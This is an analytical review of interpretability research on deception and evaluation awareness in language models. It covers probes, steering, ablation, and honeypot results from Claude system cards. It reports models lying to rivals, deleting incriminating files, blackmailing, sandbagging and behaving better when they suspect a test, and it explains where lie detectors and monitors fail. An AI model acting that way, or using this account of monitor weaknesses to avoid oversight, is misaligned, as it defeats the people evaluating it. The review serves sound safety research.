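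Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A probe trained on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 at reading the truth in conversations with rivals, where 0.5 is chance, so its readings were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read only a stored copy of the bit from the prompt. A truth probe that scores far below chance may have been tracking the prescribed answer instead of the truth.

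### Keeping a secret key

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, July 2026) looks for a deception circuit in Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates an MLP's output from the MLP's input, which lets researchers trace how one labelled feature feeds into another. Lim and colleagues define deception as intentionally withholding available information because of an explicit instruction. In a typical prompt, the system message gives the model a random string that "needs to stay hidden", and the user then asks for it.

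This study counted any reply without the string as deceptive, including gibberish and refusals such as "I can't share that", which keep a secret without giving anyone a false belief.

The search also favoured features related to secrecy. Lim and colleagues started from prompt words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" and followed the connections towards the output. They kept features that were related to secrecy, concealment or negation and that flipped the result when steered. Only two of the 112 labels on their list contain the word "deception", and neither belongs to one of the ten most frequent features. Dozens of the labels are just "secret", and one layer-8 unit appears three times under slightly different names.

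Two features fed into more of the top ten than any others did. Their labels were "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Lim and colleagues steered the two together:

| Steering | What the percentage measures | The two central features | Average control pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Of the prompts on which the model had withheld the string, the share on which it now revealed it | 100.0% | 45.8% |
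| Positive | Of the prompts on which the model had revealed the string, the share on which it now withheld it | 17.3% | 3.7% |

The controls were the 28 possible pairs of the other eight features in the top ten, with labels such as "hide / hidden" and "data privacy". The experiment shows that the central pair has more effect than other pairs from the same search, but doesn't compare it with unrelated features. The reported p-values, below 0.001, look too small for 28 controls, because the formula that Méloux and colleagues use for random networks can't give less than 1/29, or about 0.034.

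The result for negative steering is still impressive, because a model that steering had broken would be unlikely to produce the right random string. The result for positive steering is much less convincing, because broken output would count as a success and the effect was small. When Lim and colleagues amplified all ten features, the model also *revealed* the string on half of the prompts where it had been withholding it.

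These features most plausibly represent the request for confidentiality or the model's response to it, which would make them prerequisites for keeping a secret. Researchers could test whether they are linked to deception by checking whether suppressing them stops a model from lying about something nobody asked it to hide.

### Ablating deception in DistilGPT-2

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception altogether from DistilGPT-2, a very small model with 82 million parameters. Deception here means deliberately producing a factually incorrect answer to a prompt that calls for one. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements, and Kapelko scored each autoencoder feature by

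$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{highest activation on deceptive statements}}{\text{average activation on truthful statements} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each cycle ablated up to 50 of the highest-scoring features and then trained the model for five epochs on deceptive statements alone. Over ten cycles, the deception score dropped after every ablation and recovered during the training. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread across the network and entangled with its general command of language.

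The experiment supports little of this. The score compares a maximum with an average, so it can be high for a feature that doesn't distinguish the two sets. Suppose that in both sets a feature reaches 5 on one statement in a hundred and is inactive on the rest. Its average is 0.05 and its score is about 100. The experiment also uses this score to measure the model's deceptive ability, with ablated features set to zero, so a drop right after ablation is expected.

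Training on false statements could also explain why the function returned, since it teaches a model to write them whatever researchers removed beforehand. Self-repair, by contrast, happens without retraining. Most of the rise in perplexity came during this training, so it may be a side effect of narrow data. Kapelko acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison with random features. If the ablated features represent anything about deception, it is most likely the content or style of false statements.

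### Probes for strategic deception

Researchers use probes for a more practical purpose, which is to flag deception. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known recent probe on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, then tested it in scenarios such as insider trading. Jayabahu reports that it scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception that was absent from its training data.

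Such scores don't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers ask a model after its reply whether it lied, and a probe reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer. To limit false alarms, they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies trigger the probe. Its median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it lets through.

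If the probe's threshold were set to flag 1% of the honest replies in that test, it would catch about 65% of the lies. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 replies are lies. The probe would catch six or seven of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so someone checking the flagged replies would read about fifteen honest ones for each lie they found.

The probe also reads a state that comes after the lie. The follow-up question might make the model retrieve a record of an earlier intention or judge the reply afresh. Researchers could distinguish these by inserting a false reply that the model didn't write. A probe that responds just as strongly to the inserted reply is reading a judgement about the text.

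High scores can also depend on one kind of lie. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) scored 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. But in the test set, only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive replies and 4% of the larger model's came without an instruction to deceive. The detector distinguished instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but uninstructed lies barely at all, as one would expect if it mostly detects the instruction.

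*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, July 2026) tested probes on different kinds of lie from those in their training data. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model has elsewhere shown that it believes. The researchers added examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to standard training data, then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The first two columns of scores come from an ordinary linear probe at two depths in the network. The last column comes from a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, using activations from a follow-up question.

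| Lie in the test | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Trained on the same kind of lie, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

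In the last row, the probe gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies. At its default threshold, it detected 1% of these lies at the shallower depth and none at the deeper one. Moustafa and colleagues leave false-positive rates to future work. No single type of training lie was best throughout, and training on all three types together never gave the best result.

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that models represent safety-driven denials and direct fabrications in opposite ways. It seems more likely that the probe never measured lying. Chat training normally rewards true answers, but it also encourages models to deny hazardous knowledge. A probe that tracks whether a reply fits that training would give low readings to true answers in most settings, but also to false denials of hazardous knowledge.

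von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this sort of confusion directly. They built three datasets in which the truth runs against some property that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** A scoring rule and a series of examples reward false answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not express it.
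- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and breaks the rule, while a wrong answer follows it.

Each of the eight existing probes examined failed at least one test. Many also failed on models playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs, particularly when true and false answers both appeared under the same character's prompt. If each prompt had only true or only false answers, a probe could classify every answer correctly just by detecting which prompt was used.

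A new linear probe from von Klinski and colleagues passed all three tests. They trained it on elementary facts and included answers that conflict with instructions. But they count a statement as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant, even if the statement agrees with the character the model is playing. This definition is sensible for protecting users from false information, and it means the probe detects statements that are false according to the assistant, whether or not there is an intent to mislead.

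### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Developers worry most about lies that nobody requested, which are also the hardest to collect. In *Rift* (2026), models played a bluffing game in which they had to make the user believe something false but could invent the lie themselves. An internal measure distinguished every lie from a truthful reply that a model gave about the same fact when helping a teammate. This design removes the objection that the researchers supplied the false answer. However, the bluffing prompt still gave the model the goal of misleading someone, and the teammate prompt didn't, so the design doesn't fully remove the objection that the researchers told the model to lie, as *Rift* claims it does.

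Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B either an instruction to deceive or a scenario with an incentive to do so. Another model then judged whether each reply in the incentive scenarios was honest, an omission or a fabrication. Directions computed from the replies in the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, so they shared a component. Directions computed at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began, had cosine similarities of only 0.05 and 0.01.

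The model may therefore start in different states in the two settings, and these states may become similar once it is writing something false or incomplete. The shared component would then be a downstream effect, though it could also be an intention that forms during the reply.

Probing and steering worked best at different token positions. In the incentive scenarios, probes that read the reply reached 93% balanced accuracy, while those that read the last prompt token reached 53%, barely above chance. But directions computed at the last prompt token were best for steering. Adding the last-token direction from instructed fabrication in these scenarios raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. Subtracting it made 97% of the fabricated replies honest, compared with 35% for random directions, though few scenarios had produced a fabrication before steering.

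The instructed direction comes from comparing prompts instructing the model to deceive with prompts instructing it to be honest, so adding the direction to another prompt may work much like adding the instruction to deceive. A model could lie for an incentive without entering the state that this instruction produces.

### Suppressing "deception" and asking about experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used such features to draw a conclusion about models' self-reports. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to keep focusing on its own focus and then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. While it answered, they steered autoencoder features related to deception and role-play, with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character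 or persona". The features came from an existing autoencoder, so deception in this experiment means whatever the labels mean.

Berg and colleagues steered two to four of the features together in each trial. The model generated a claim to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 trials with them amplified. They write that, taken at face value, this implies that models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience rather than their affirmations". They don't claim that current models are conscious.

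The inference depends on what the features carry:

| If the features carry | Suppressing them would | The model's usual denials would be |
|---|---|---|
| An intent to mislead | Stop a lie | Insincere |
| The concept of pretence or illusion | Remove an idea that the model uses in its denials | Possibly sincere |
| Something that affects what the model represents as true of itself | Change the belief behind the answer | Sincere |

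Some of the replies produced with amplified features fit the second row well. In one, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it described its words as "a fabrication of awareness". Amplifying a concept of fakery might make a model write about fakery, and it will then tend to call its own awareness fake, which it can do without lying.

Berg and colleagues argue, among other things, that if the claims of experience were a performance for the user, amplifying role-play should have produced more of them, but it produced fewer. This is a fair point against one sceptical explanation. But as they acknowledge, a model could also reproduce the way people write about their inner lives without representing this as role-play. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this is what happens. If so, the claims would not depend on deception features,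 and the effect of steering would need another explanation.

The paper's best evidence for the deception label comes from TruthfulQA. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and it was more truthful with them suppressed in 28 of 29 categories. So the features affect more than talk about consciousness. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and someone who repeats a misconception usually isn't lying, so the result connects the features to falsehood but not specifically to deception. It also doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less so.

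Berg and colleagues also repeated the steering with three control prompts, which asked for a history of Rome, asked for ideas about consciousness, or gave no preparation. The model never claimed experience after any of them, even with the features suppressed. They take this as evidence that the effect is specific to self-reference. But the result fits poorly with the idea that models are role-playing when they deny experience, because suppressing the role-play should then have changed the denials after the control prompts too. A defender could say that there is an experience to report only during self-reference. In that case the denials after the control prompts were honest and can't count as support for the role-play idea, although Berg and colleagues suggest they do.

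Steering may also have merely switched off the training that makes chat models disclaim consciousness. Berg and colleagues checked whether the same steering unlocked violent, sexual or other content that training discourages, and it mostly didn't. This is evidence against a general loosening of restrictions, but steering could still have affected the trained disclaimers alone. The study lacks a comparison with unrelated features of similar strength. It also doesn't establish that the features are active when the model denies experience without steering. Steering can have an effect even when they aren't, as in Bal's toy network.

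Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on questions with known answers, including cases where models deny having dangerous knowledge that they very likely have. Their most reliable classifier flagged these denials as untruthful but found no clear sign of untruthfulness when models denied being sentient. With a self-referential prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's average probability of answering "Yes" rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the classifier's reading rose only from 0.20 to 0.22.

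This counts against the idea that the denials are lies, although the classifier could be tracking some other property, as many lie detectors do, and nobody can check it against the truth about sentience. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that suppressing the features may make a model believe it is sentient rather than stop it from lying. They propose combining the classifier with steering. If the classifier already indicated a belief in sentience before steering, and only the model's answer changed, the case for a lie would be much stronger. If the classifier's output changed along with the answer, steering probably altered the belief.

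### Isolating the intent to mislead

None of these studies of deception features varied whether the recipient already knew the truth, although a false statement can't mislead someone who does. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, varied this but studied only behaviour, not features. A model plays a trading system that has acted on a secret tip, and is then asked whether it received non-public information. The manager who receives the report already knows about the tip in one version but not in the other.

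The models' preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B when she didn't know. The difference was 59 and 25 points when the question was framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively. Shkolnikov measured the preference before the model picked a word, because random sampling can produce a false answer that the model ranked lower. Researchers who sort individual replies into "honest" and "deceptive" would count such accidents as deceptive.

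Even this result has another explanation, since people also tend to acknowledge what their listener already knows without having planned to deceive anyone. To isolate the intent, an experiment would have to vary the recipient's knowledge together with the other properties:

| Situation | Knows the truth | Told to answer falsely | Role-play | Secrecy | False statement | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
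| Claims that skipped tests passed, to get a better score | On | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| Mentions only true details, so that the user assumes the tests passed | On | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Follows an order to give a false report to someone who knows the facts | On | On | Off | Off | On | Off |
| Writes a villain's lie for a story | On | Off | On | Off | On | Off |
| Openly declines to reveal a password | On | Off | Off | On | Off | Off |
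| Makes an honest mistake | Off | Off | Off | Off | On | Off |

A state that is active only in the first two situations would be a good candidate. Researchers would then remove it and check that the model stops misleading people in both ways but can still write the villain's lines, keep the password and state the facts when asked directly. Adding the state should make the model choose whatever would mislead the particular recipient, which may be the truth if the recipient distrusts everything the model writes. If the model just starts producing falsehoods, the state represents something other than deception.

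The search could still fail if the intent has no compact counterpart inside the model, which Smith and colleagues argue is possible. Even a successful search would not show where the goal came from. In Shkolnikov's experiments, giving the model a motive to conceal the tip had much less effect than spelling out the strategy of concealment, which raised the preference for concealing it by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

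## Whether test awareness inside a model drives what it says and does

A model might behave honestly throughout a safety test only because it has recognised the test. Recognising a test is part of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. This includes knowing that it is a language model, who developed it, and whether it is being trained, tested or used normally.

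Most experiments study only whether a model can tell a test from real use, partly because researchers can easily write two contrasting sets of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. They can't so easily vary whether the model is a language model.

The question also matters to developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for deception in 2025 and couldn't rule out that its low deception rates were partly due to test awareness. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

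### Cue, judgement, statement and conduct

Suppose a model is working as a company's assistant. It reads emails suggesting that an audit will expose its own misconduct, and that nobody will log file deletions during tonight's maintenance. "Test awareness" could then refer to any of four things:

| | Example | How researchers study it |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The emails offer a suspiciously convenient chance to destroy evidence | Change the prompt |
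| Internal distinction | Activations differ from those in ordinary office work | Train a probe |
| Statement | The model writes that this looks like a test | Have another model read the reply |
| Changed conduct | The model leaves the files alone, but would have deleted them in real use | Count harmful actions |

The target is the model's judgement that the situation is a test. The model's statement is a downstream effect of that judgement, and so is its changed conduct if the judgement causes it. The internal distinction could be the judgement itself or a correlate that tracks a cue, such as a state that responds to the style of the emails.

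A model's behaviour can also change for reasons other than its internal judgement that it is being tested. An odd email could make a model more careful without making it suspect a test. Once a model has written "this is a test", those words become input for everything it writes next, so they could improve its behaviour even if the earlier internal state had no other influence.

### Recognising the format of a test

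In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models whether conversations came from tests or from real use. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819, where 0.5 is chance.

Much of this ability came from recognising the format of typical tests. The best score dropped to 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, on a set of 5,733 prompts in which some real requests look like benchmark questions and some test questions look like casual chat. Llama correctly classified more than 90% of the test prompts in benchmark format, but it also classified nearly all the real requests in that format as tests.

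Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B using questions that ask a model whether its developers are overseeing it. They then added a sentence to every question saying that the assistant was being tested. The model's accuracy at telling the two kinds of question apart fell from 0.575 to 0.427, while the probe still scored 0.991. They conclude that the added sentence changed the model's answer but left its internal representation of the distinction intact.

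A simpler explanation is that the added sentence changed the model's own judgement, as the share of questions that the model classified as tests rose by 42 percentage points. If so, the probe was still separating the two original sets of questions after that judgement had changed, which would make its direction at least partly a cue correlate. The probe's readings may also have shifted towards "test" on every question, but its score wouldn't show this because it measures only how well the readings separate the two sets.

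A small experiment with a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 3 1B also suggests that format matters. None of the autoencoder's entries had a cosine above 0.20 with the probe's direction, and several of the closest promoted digits, capital letters or fragments of other scripts. One interpretable entry, related to words like "statement", had an average activation of 12.3 on tests in benchmark format and 0.04 on tests in casual format. Nayan and colleagues describe this experiment as exploratory.

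### Steering that works where correlation fails

Heidari and colleagues measured both the internal distinction and the statement in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed their direction from the 16 pairs of prompts described earlier, which mention either a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested it on real conversations and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At its best layer, the direction separated the conversations from the MASK questions with a score above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

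The direction comes from closely matched prompts, so it is less likely to reflect style or topic. But the conversations and benchmark questions used to test it differ in topic, style and length, so it could score well by tracking one of those differences. In Nemotron, the largest model, the direction separated the two sets at the last token only in the first few layers, where it seems more likely to reflect particular words than a judgement about the whole situation. When the researchers averaged over all the tokens, middle layers also separated the two sets, but with the sign reversed.

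The researchers measured stated test awareness by collecting three replies to each of 1,000 MASK questions. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 0 (no sign of test awareness) to 3 (test awareness changes the answer). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0, and no more than 0.2% scored 2 or 3.

The reading along the direction hardly predicted which replies would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in magnitude at every layer. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was below the one for random directions. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B (0.188, against 0.134 for random directions) and Olmo3-7B (0.159, against 0.124).

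These correlations are less damning than they look, because statements were so rare. If a share $p$ of replies scores above zero, even a perfect predictor can only reach a rank correlation of about

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For Qwen3-32B, where $p$ was 5.3%, the maximum possible correlation is 0.39, so the observed value was almost half the maximum. For Nemotron, where $p$ was 0.17%, the maximum is only 0.07. A real link therefore couldn't have produced a clearly visible correlation in Nemotron, although Heidari and colleagues argue that it would have done so even with most scores at zero. All the questions also came from a test, so the model's judgement may have varied little between them. The comparison with random directions is more informative, and it gives little sign of a link.

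The scoring also sometimes picked up something other than test awareness. Some replies that scored 1 suggested that a reporter in the scenario might be testing the spokesperson the model was playing, which isn't awareness that someone is testing the model. Under a second set of instructions, with a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 scored 57–67% of the replies from the trained Olmo models above zero. When the researchers read 80 replies that had scored high on this scale and 0 on the original one, only four explicitly mentioned a test. Most of the others were about staying in a role or following instructions.

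Steering had a much clearer effect. Pushing activations towards the "AI evaluator" side raised the average score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, with many empty replies. Steering in the opposite direction didn't reliably lower the score, but the average was already below 0.1, so it had little room to fall.

Together, these results show that the direction *can* produce statements about being tested. They don't show that it produces the few that the models make on their own. At least three explanations fit:

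- The direction carries the judgement, but the models seldom mention it.
- It carries the concept of an evaluator, and adding it makes a model write about evaluation, much as amplifying a concept of fakery might make a model call its own awareness fake.
- Adding it opens a route to the statement that ordinary prompts don't use.

Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a baseline for their probe and their correlations, but don't report doing so for steering. Part of the increase could therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction, although a random disturbance seems unlikely to make a model write about tests in particular.

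A removal test needs a model that often mentions tests unprompted. Nayan and colleagues cite one from Abdelnabi and Salem (2025). The reasoning model QwQ-32B mentioned being tested in 17.8% of cases. Steering one way raised this share to 58.0%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.8%. This is better evidence that the steered direction contributes to the model's ordinary statements about being tested, though the direction could represent either the judgement that it is being tested or a later plan to mention the test.

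In the Olmo models, the direction already separated tests from conversations before any chat training, and so before anyone had trained the models to behave well in tests. After the first stage of chat training, it separated them better and the models mentioned tests more often. The direction hardly changed after that, with cosines of at least 0.998 between later stages.

### Opposite effects on safety

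In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues used steering to change model behaviour. According to Heidari and colleagues, who took their 16 pairs of prompts from that work, it found that intervening on activations can weaken the behaviour a model shows only under test and bring its outputs closer to those in ordinary use.

Nayan and colleagues also tried to change the models' behavior by steering them. Steering at a single layer changed the scores of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B for telling tests from real use by at most 0.017. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at layers 4, 9 and 15 together reduced the same score by 0.123, while a random vector at the same layers changed it by 0.009. They conclude that the intervention has to cover several layers. But the single-layer and three-layer results come from different models, and adding a vector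 at three layers is also a stronger intervention than adding one at a single layer. Either could explain the difference.

The same steering changed how Llama responded to harmful requests. Across 200 such requests, steering towards "deployment" lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "evaluation" raised it by the same amount. Random vectors had no such effect. The model became *less* safe when the steering should have made it more aware of a test, which is the reverse of what developers fear.

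A possible reason is that "evaluation" combines two ideas, that a situation isn't real and that someone is judging the reply. Nayan and colleagues varied the wording of harmful requests in 35 models. Stating that the situation was real lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2%, and stating that a grader would assess the reply lowered it to 13.2%. But calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. So a direction that separates test prompts from real ones could make a model less careful if it mostly represents "this isn't real", or more careful if it represents "someone is judging this".

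The different measures of awareness were also largely unrelated across models. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Models that were better at telling test conversations from real ones changed their response to harmful requests less when the framing changed (−0.79). How well a model classified conversations had almost no relation to how well a probe could read the distinction from its activations (−0.11).

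### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most direct experiments on misconduct come from Anthropic's system cards, which report tests of each new model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the results of suppressing 14 vectors that might carry or support test awareness.

Ten of the fourteen vectors were sparse autoencoder features. Four of these had become more active on misconduct tests during training, and were labeled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The other six had labels such as "Fantasy / fiction" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The remaining four vectors came from contrasts between prompts, such as one that states the assistant is being tested and another that states it is talking with a user.

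The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave with little apparent risk. The emails about the audit are based on one of them. The researchers also used two other sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Claude Sonnet 4.5 says it is a test | Misconduct before suppression | Misconduct after suppression | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
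| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the vectors made the model mention a test less often. Most vectors left misconduct at 0% or raised it to 1–5%. Suppressing ten random autoencoder features also made these mentions somewhat less frequent but never produced misconduct. General disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain the misconduct, at least for the autoencoder features, which had the same length as the random ones. The control is weaker for the vectors from prompt contrasts, because the researchers didn't match those vectors and the random features for length.

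In one honeypot scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. After the researchers suppressed the vector that distinguishes testing from conversation, it deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that the refusal depended partly on an awareness of being tested that the model hadn't put into words. But the steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which Anthropic says is unusual when unsteered models misbehave in these scenarios. The suppression may have made the model take every available action, or slightly damaged its reasoning.

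In longer conversations with another model acting as an auditor, suppression made Claude more willing to follow harmful instructions but didn't make it pursue harmful goals of its own. Claude also tended to misbehave more in conditions where it mentioned tests less often. Anthropic offers two explanations for this. An internal state may both restrain the model and make it mention the test, or mentioning the test may itself restrain the model.

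The researchers also tested whether the features matter when nobody intervenes, by collecting ten replies to each honeypot from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the earlier version because the final one gave too few replies that didn't mention a test. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the activations of the four features that had grown during training predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Activations on the prompt alone predicted it even less well. This is some evidence that the features play a part in ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of why the model misbehaves on some occasions and not others.

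### Later Claude models

Test awareness has continued to complicate Anthropic's results. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic left out the full results of three sets of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic presumed that it was also aware of this when it didn't say so.

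In Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic suppressed similar test-awareness vectors, including one based on Hua and colleagues' prompts. In the auditor's conversations, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved modestly more, but suppressing random features had a similar, weaker effect. Suppressing some of the awareness vectors, but not random ones, slightly increased blackmail. Research sabotage and framing someone for crimes didn't change. Anthropic also checked whether the model was hiding knowledge of biology during tests. Suppressing test awareness didn't significantly change its scores, and neither did steering with a refusal direction.

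Anthropic infers from these small effects that test awareness is less salient to Opus 4.5 than to Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 4.5 and found that it mentioned being tested in 12.7% of scenarios without written reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. When asked directly, however, it was 2–3% more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use. This complicates Anthropic's inference, because a model can mention tests less often yet be slightly better at recognizing them. Anthropic also notes that it used somewhat different vectors and tests for the two models, so the smaller effects in Opus 4.5 may partly come from those differences.

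The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes similar findings from the next Opus card. The model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, and suppressing the relevant representations led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misconduct. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made Claude Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

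In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests much more often than its predecessors, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic describes the effects on behaviour so far as "only modest".

### Whether awareness is a prerequisite of better conduct

The Sonnet 4.5 results suggest that something Anthropic suppressed contributes to good conduct in a minority of honeypots, though even the most effective vector left more than 90% of the good conduct intact. If that something is test awareness, it is a prerequisite in Aru and colleagues' looser sense, which doesn't require it to be necessary.

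This doesn't prove that the rest is independent of test awareness. The researchers suppressed one vector at a time, and if several carry the judgement, the others may have been enough. In the earlier version of the model, suppressing almost any of the vectors eliminated statements about tests, and misconduct rose more than in the final version, sometimes above the rate for Claude Sonnet 4. That is consistent with more complete removal having larger effects, but the earlier version already misbehaved occasionally before the suppression. Anthropic reads the difference between the versions as evidence that later training also improved the model's conduct in ways unrelated to test awareness.

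The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, gives another argument that most of the improvement is real. He points out that the model also behaved better in tests that gave it too little context to tell them apart from situations it could easily meet in real use. This is a good argument against test awareness as the main explanation, though thezvi thinks it still had some influence in many of the tests.

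A harder problem is that suppression may have changed something other than awareness. Google DeepMind's team worried that the vectors might contain concepts related to misalignment. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompt contrasts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to encode ethics. But the feature "Fake or suspicious content", which had some of the strongest effects in the auditor's conversations, promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious". Many of the scenarios involve fraud, so suppressing this feature could make the model worse at detecting wrongdoing, whether or not it suspects a test.

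Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring more than misconduct:

| What suppression removes | "Is this a test?" | "Would this be wrong?" | Conduct in scenarios the model already takes to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgement that this is a test | "Yes" less often | Still "Yes" | Unchanged |
| Recognition of fraud | Unchanged | "Yes" less often | Gets worse |
| A habit of stopping to think before acting | Unchanged | Still "Yes" | Gets worse |
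| Only the words "this is a test" | Unchanged | Still "Yes" | Unchanged |

The existing results don't all fit the same row. In one of the auditor's scenarios, the model had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". With "Fake or suspicious content" suppressed, it used the data while writing that this violated the company's policy, so it still recognised the violation. The deleted files fit better with the loss of a habit of reflection.

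The last column is the most useful, and some of Anthropic's tests come close to it. The model rarely called the financial crimes scenarios a test, and suppression caused no misconduct there, as expected if the vectors carry test awareness. However, Opus 4.5 also seldom mentioned tests in the scenarios about deceiving or flattering users, yet suppressing several of the vectors made it behave worse. Suppressing others improved its behavior, and random vectors sometimes had effects of similar size, so a general disturbance to the model may explain much of the change. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so we can't be certain that the model took either set of scenarios to be real.

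Anthropic's two explanations for the link between statements and conduct are easier to tell apart, because the experiment doesn't require finding the right vector. Researchers could leave the activations alone, discard any sentence in which the model mentions a test, and have the model write a replacement. If misconduct then increased, the statements themselves would have been reducing it.
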